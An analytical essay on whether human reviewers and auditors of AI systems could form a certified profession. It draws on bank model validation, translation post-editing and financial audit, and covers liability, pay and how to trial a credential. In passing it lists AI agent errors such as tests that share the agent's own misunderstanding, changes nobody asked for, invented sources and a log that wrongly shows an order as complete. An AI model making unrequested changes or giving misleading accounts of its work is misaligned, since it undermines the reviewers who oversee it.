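Cyprus Mail's *AI adoption highlights need for human oversight skills* reports Shilpi Handa's argument that AI will create work for people who check it even as it removes routine work. Handa is an associate research director at the market research firm IDC. Some security products now act by themselves and tell people afterwards, and buyers often have only the vendor's own figures for their accuracy. Handa proposes "AI Validation-as-a-Service", in which independent people verify an AI system's decisions for a fee. She also proposes an "AI Judgement Quotient", meaning a person's ability to know when to trust an AI output and when to challenge it. Scoring that ability would require testing people on outputs with known answers and measuring their catch rate and false alarm rate.

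IAPP, the association for privacy specialists, called for a professional AI governance workforce while the EU AI Act was still a draft. It cites its own field, where demand for staff grew much faster than supply once regulators required organisations to appoint qualified people. IAPP wants to train AI governance staff before a similar shortage develops. It predicts a need for "hundreds of thousands" of them but gives no calculation.

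*A new frontier*, in the Journal of Accountancy, proposes that American certified public accountants (CPAs) evaluate AI systems much as they already examine the security controls of companies that handle other firms' data. It argues that CPAs are suited to this work because they have a licence, professional standards and a duty of independence.

The most developed plan is the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). "Assurance" here means measuring and reporting how trustworthy an AI system is. The government considered certifying people, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with people because the other two options depend on technical standards that are still immature. In June 2026 it launched a consortium, led by the computing institute BCS, with a year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and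 to map the information that assurance providers need. The other members include the national standards and accreditation bodies (BCS, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that this work was under way but that the field still had no agreed competency framework or professional body. Certification would probably begin with AI auditors.

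| Proposer | What people would check | What the proposer stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Handa, IDC | Individual AI decisions | IDC sells research on services of this kind |
| IAPP | An organisation's rules and processes for AI | It sells training and a certificate |
| US accountants | A system's controls or how well it works | New work for CPAs |
| UK government and BCS | AI systems and the organisations behind them | Economic growth, and members for professional bodies |

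IDC, for example, sells *AI Attestation Services*, a report about independent reviewers of AI models. Such commercial interests are a reason to treat forecasts of demand with caution, though they don't refute a proposal. The UK government estimates that the country's AI assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, nearly nineteen times as much. The BCS announcement repeats these figures and also quotes a techUK director who thinks the market could grow six-fold over the next decade.

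### Checking an output or auditing a system

Only Handa's proposal is mainly about checking individual decisions. The others are about auditing whole systems, which is a different job. An auditor of the shop's refund agent would test whether the payment cap works, estimate the error rate from a sample, and find out who can stop the agent. A reviewer would check individual refunds, for example by looking at the photograph of a broken kettle. The auditor could reasonably approve an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong, even though that might mean four wrong payments among the day's 400. The reviewer could stop all four without noticing that a faulty rule had caused them.

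Auditing an AI system and checking its outputs are both called "validation", but they require different skills. Auditing requires sampling, test design and the ability to read logs, which are much the same for a refund agent and a recruitment agent. Checking an output requires knowledge of the agent's field, such as refunds or recruitment.

Independence also means different things in these proposals. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. They call a check "first-party" if a company examines itself, "second-party" if it hires the examiner, and "third-party" if the examiner has no contract with it. By these definitions, much of what the UK government calls third-party assurance is second-party, because the company under examination is the customer. Validation as a service is also second-party if the company that runs the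 AI system pays for it.

### Bank model validators

For many years, banks have employed people to check models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance, which bankers know as SR 11-7, did much to define the job. It covers models that turn data into numerical estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

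Its central idea is "effective challenge", which depends on three conditions. Validators need incentives to find faults, so they generally should not have built the model, use it or have a stake in its approval. They need competence in both the mathematics and the business that uses the model. They also need influence, including explicit authority to challenge developers and a manager senior enough to get faults fixed. If the faults are too severe, the bank should reject the model.

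The validators examine whether the model's design makes sense, monitor whether it still works as intended, and compare its estimates with what happened. The guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year and to study overrides, the cases in which staff set aside a model's result. If overrides are frequent, or usually improve on the model, the model probably needs repair. A company could use the cases in which reviewers overrule an agent in the same way.

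The guidance warns that users are less likely to challenge a result that favours them, which matters when choosing who should review an agent's work. A sales manager, for example, might question an agent's forecast of poor sales but accept one that triggers a bonus.

In April 2026 US regulators replaced this text with a shorter one, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge but drops the annual minimum, and says that the rigour of a review matters more than how the bank organises its departments. It is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

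In a footnote, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not an agent that answers customers' complaints. Banks should still apply their general risk management to generative and agentic AI, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains. The regulators said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

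The exclusion leaves the most established checking job without specific federal guidance for the systems that most need checking. Parts of the method would still apply. A bank can compare the refunds an agent paid with those it should have paid, but it can't easily examine the design of a supplier's language model.

Tech Jacks Solutions' careers guide *AI Model Validator* puts average pay for model validation analysts at about $114,000 a year, based on 91 salaries, and treats a postgraduate degree in a quantitative subject as essential. But SR 11-7 did not require validators to hold a licence. Banks hired them because regulators expected the work and would ask to see it. Regulators have now relaxed that expectation, so the number of validators banks keep will show how much of the demand came from supervision.

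### Translators who correct machines

Post-editors, who correct machine translations, are a closer precedent for someone who reviews an agent's work than bank validators are, because they check outputs one after another, while bank validators mostly check models.

The international standard for post-editors is ISO 18587. ISO (2017) distinguishes light post-editing, which makes a text understandable, from full post-editing, which should produce something comparable to a human translation. Clients therefore have to specify the quality they need before work starts. The standard also covers competence, qualifications and professionalism, and one way to qualify is with a translation degree. According to a trade blog's guide, *ISO 18587*, people with a degree in another subject can qualify with two years' experience in translation or post-editing.

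Crossley explains in *ISO 18587* that outside auditors can certify a translation company against the standard. The certificate shows a client that the company follows the process and uses qualified people, but it doesn't measure how many errors a given post-editor misses.

Some companies measure that separately. The linguists who prepared the translations for *LangMark* (2025), a collection of corrected machine translations, had more than five years' experience and a specialist subject. The company still assessed the quality of their work regularly, and could then retrain or reassign them.

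Checking machine output can be a recognised job with its own standard, as post-editing of machine translations is, but recognition does not guarantee good conditions. In the *Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025), translators who did more post-editing reported less control over their work, lower wellbeing and less fair pay. They also reported enjoying post-editing more, perhaps because those who like it choose to do more of it.

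### Financial auditors

Unlike the other two precedents, financial audit involves licences, legal duties and possible lawsuits from a client's investors. Auditors check a sample of transactions and then give an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

The weakness of the arrangement is that the company pays its own auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors of listed American companies from selling them many other services, required the lead partners on an audit to change every five years, and created a public body to inspect audit firms.

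Such rules don't prevent every failure. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. EY had audited the company for about a decade and had reportedly relied on documents from a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from a bank. The auditors were qualified and the firm was large, but the evidence came from the wrong source. The pizza order that looked complete in the agent's log had a similar problem.

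These cases show that a licence can't replace independent evidence, and that who pays the checker matters as much as the checker's expertise. We can't infer from them how often audits fail, because nobody can count the frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred.

The accountants' proposal for AI has a similar weakness. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that an evaluation starts with a "scope negotiation", in which the vendor's assessment of its own risks helps determine the criteria. A vendor could therefore pass a demanding examination that misses important risks. For example, an examiner might confirm that a recruitment agent keeps CVs secure without testing whether it rejects good applicants.

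In all three fields, a regulator, investor or client outside the checker's own team demands the check. AI assurance often lacks this outside demand. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* notes that there is no single rule for who inside an organisation is responsible for assurance. Groves and colleagues' interviewees expected regulation and market pressure to do the most to create a profession.

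### What a standard for validators would contain

A standard for people who check AI outputs could borrow requirements for competence, incentives and influence from bank model validation, an agreed level of quality from machine translation post-editing, and rules on records and liability from audit. It would also have to require knowledge of how AI systems fail. The EU AI Act already requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence and authority, but it does not define competence.

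The table shows such a standard applied to two jobs at the online shop. An agent has changed the payment software to accept vouchers, and a developer reviews the code. Another agent has drafted a contract with a kettle manufacturer, and a lawyer reviews the draft.

| Part of the standard | Reviewer of AI-written code | Reviewer of an AI-drafted contract |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | The programming language and how the shop takes payment | Contract law and how the shop buys goods |
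| Typical AI errors | Tests that share the agent's misunderstanding, changes nobody asked for | Invented sources, clauses that contradict each other, missing terms |
| Evidence | Run the program and try a voucher refund in a safe copy | Read the law itself and compare the draft with what the parties agreed |
| Authority | Can block the change | Can stop the contract from going out for signature |
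| Independence | Did not instruct the agent and gets no bonus for the release | Does not earn commission on the deal |
| Records | Version reviewed, tests run, doubts that remain | Draft reviewed, sources read, points left to the client |
| Liability | Usually the employer's | The employer's, or an outside lawyer's and their insurer's |

The developer can test the code by running it, and version control lets the shop restore the old program if something goes wrong, although the shop may not recover money already refunded. The shop can't test a contract this way, so if the draft omits who pays for a product recall, it may only find out three years later, when the kettles start to overheat. Contract review therefore has to rely more on the reviewer's knowledge, and the shop will get much less feedback on how good its reviewer is.

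Terms missing from a contract are especially hard to catch, because a lawyer can read the whole draft and find every sentence acceptable. One remedy is for the lawyer to record their own view first by listing the terms the contract needs before opening the draft.

Liability would affect the price of a review. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious mistake, each mistake costs the client £50,000, and an outside reviewer catches 90% of them. If the reviewer has to pay for every mistake that gets through, the expected cost per contract is

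0.05 × 0.1 × £50,000 = £250

A reviewer who charges £100 couldn't afford that. Either the fee would have to rise or the agreement would have to cap the liability, which would move the risk back to the client. At a catch rate of 60%, the expected cost would be £1,000, so an insurer would have good reason to find out how well each reviewer performs.

Personal liability would be much harder to justify for an employee. A developer given 18 minutes to read 2,000 lines would take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. A fair standard would hold reviewers responsible for negligence and their employers for the caseload. It should also let reviewers record that they did not have time for a proper check.

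### Is checking separable from the subject?

Both rows on subject knowledge describe what developers and lawyers already learn. One objection to a separate profession of validators is that they would have little else to learn.

In *What the Harm?* (2024), professional translators and students corrected machine translations from English into Italian. One translation used "supervisionando" for "overseeing", which was a poor choice of word. The professionals replaced it, while the students corrected its grammatical gender but kept the word, probably because their English was weaker. A course on the typical errors of translation software would not have taught them the English they lacked. This is one example from a study of gender bias, so it doesn't show how often a correction depends on subject knowledge.

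Some checking skills, such as comparing an agent's account with the original record, seem to transfer between subjects, but they might fill a short course rather than a degree. Groves and colleagues similarly recommend that bodies training auditors of AI systems separate general skills from sector-specific ones and offer certificates in modular tracks. Research for the UK government found that every AI audit role needs specialist knowledge of a sector.

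For checking outputs, the case for adding a module to existing professional training is stronger than the case for creating a new profession. A lawyer who has studied AI errors should review contracts, rather than an AI validator who has studied some law. The case for a separate profession is better for system audits, where more of the method is the same in every sector. Even there, the training barely exists yet. "There's no university course for this," a practitioner says in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the accountants' institute ICAEW.

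### Would a certificate predict the catch rate?

Training reviewers in AI doesn't guarantee that they will catch most errors. In a trial in Pakistan, ChatGPT's wrong advice misled doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

A better exam would give candidates real work to check, some of it with planted errors. Airport screeners' scores on planted threats predict how well they find real prohibited items, so such a test can measure something useful. But the exam has to be long enough. The table shows how often luck would decide the result if candidates had to catch 80% of the planted errors.

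| Errors in the exam | Chance that someone who catches 70% passes | Chance that someone who catches 85% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 7% |

An exam with 100 errors would also need many correct cases to measure false alarms. At five minutes a case, 200 cases would take almost 17 hours. This could be practical for refunds, but not for contracts that take an hour each. For slower work, certifiers would have to use exams with fewer cases, whose results depend more on luck, or collect results over months of ordinary work.

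Exam candidates also expect mistakes, whereas reviewers at work see them rarely and so are more likely to miss them (the low-prevalence effect). An exam can therefore show that someone can recognise a mistake, but not that they will stay attentive at work. Employers would have to keep testing certified staff with planted errors after hiring them, as the company behind *LangMark* kept assessing its experienced linguists.

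### Poorly paid clicking

Validation could become piecework. If a company pays £1 per case, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each earns £12 an hour, and one who spends 30 seconds earns £120. Reviewers who need the money can't be expected to choose the slower pace, and certifying them doesn't remove the incentive to rush.

The translators' experience makes this a realistic worry, but it also suggests what to change. The Institute of Translation and Interpreting, a British professional body, reports that translators' experience of post-editing depends on their working conditions (ITI, 2026). Those with unclear rates, little control over their work and no say in how projects run reported lower wellbeing and were more likely to consider leaving. Translators with steady work and fair, transparent arrangements were more satisfied. The survey can't prove that better conditions caused the satisfaction,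 because better translators may get better terms.

Bank validators also check a machine's work for a living and earn far more. Their mathematical skills are scarce, and they can hold up a model the bank wants to use. A certificate alone would give output reviewers neither those skills nor that power. A standard could help more directly by requiring hourly pay, a maximum caseload and the power to reject work without losing income. Some companies would then find human review too expensive and drop it, which is better than paying for reviews that nobody really carries out.

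### Fewer reviewers

A licence, unlike a voluntary certificate, bars people without it from doing the work. Even if licensed reviewers are better, there may be too few of them. Suppose unlicensed reviewers can check every case and catch 60% of mistakes. Requiring a licence raises the catch rate to 80% but leaves only enough reviewers for half the cases. If those cases are chosen at random, licensed reviewers catch 40% of all mistakes, a third fewer than the unlicensed reviewers did. In this example, the licence increases the number of mistakes caught only if the remaining reviewers can check more than 75% of cases.

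Newcomers also bear costs. Tech Jacks Solutions lists exam fees of $649 to $799 for IAPP's AI governance certificate and estimates 60 to 100 hours of study. For someone who earns $30 an hour, that study time is worth $1,800 to $3,000, far more than the exam fee. Experienced workers without degrees could be shut out of jobs they already do well.

One answer is to reserve licensed reviewers for the cases that matter most. If the riskier half of the cases contains 90% of the mistakes, licensed reviewers who check only that half stop 72% of all mistakes, more than the 60% that unlicensed reviewers stop. Another answer is to let anyone take the practical exam, however they learned the job. The UK plan begins with a voluntary code, and the government says that a regulated body for AI assurance may be premature.

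### A syllabus that goes out of date

ISO registered its post-editing project in 2012 and published the standard five years later. Experts began to revise it in October 2023, because translators now use general-purpose language models as well as dedicated translation systems. Crossley reported that the experts hoped to publish the revision in October 2026, but DIN (2026), the German standards body, was still collecting public comments on the draft until 11 November. An agent's supplier may replace the underlying model several times in those three years, and each replacement can bring new kinds of mistakes.

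The standard partly allows for this problem by setting requirements for the human work and leaving out the translation systems, because those systems were changing too quickly. A syllabus for validators could also focus on the human work, teaching people how to get independent evidence, sample cases and test a new version of an agent. A short module on current errors could change every few months, and validators could retake a practical test each year. Reviewers would also need to keep doing some of the underlying work, since people may lose skills they don't practise.

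This answer works less well if software takes over most of the checking. The introduction to the 2017 standard states that no machine translation was equal to human translation, so quality still depended on people. A profession built on a similar assumption about agents could spend years defending work that no longer needs doing. This also favours a short qualification on top of an existing trade. A lawyer who has spent 20 hours learning about AI errors loses little if better checkers make the course obsolete, whereas someone with a three-year degree in AI validation might lose a career.

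### A trial of a credential

If certified applicants review AI outputs better than others, the certificate is useful to employers. But that wouldn't prove the course provider's claim that its course makes people better reviewers, because certified reviewers could do better only because careful people sign up for courses.

To test the exam, a company could give it to all its new reviewers, keep the results from their managers, and let everyone start work whether or not they passed. Three months later, it would compare the exam scores with the share of planted errors each person caught in ordinary work. The comparison should control for experience, because an exam that only identifies people with ten years in the job would give employers no information beyond what is already on a CV.

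To test the course, the company would assign reviewers at random to take it now or later. Those who wait should spend the same number of hours on ordinary practice in their subject, so that any difference between the groups isn't just due to extra training time. Both groups would then review real work with occasional planted errors.

Such a trial needs more people than one shop employs. As with the shop's test for fading skills, detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 planted errors in each group, if every result is independent. But results from the same person tend to be alike. If each reviewer sees m planted errors and the correlation between any two of that person's results is ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of

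1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 680 planted errors, or 68 reviewers, so the whole trial needs 136 reviewers. At one planted error per reviewer per week, it would take ten weeks. Several companies could run the trial together, or the UK consortium could organise it before anyone sells a certificate based on its skills framework.

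The organisers should decide in advance what result would count as success. The trial should report false alarms and time per case as well as the catch rate. It should run separately for code and for contracts, since a course that helps with one may not help with the other. Whoever sells the certificate should not choose the planted errors or mark the results.
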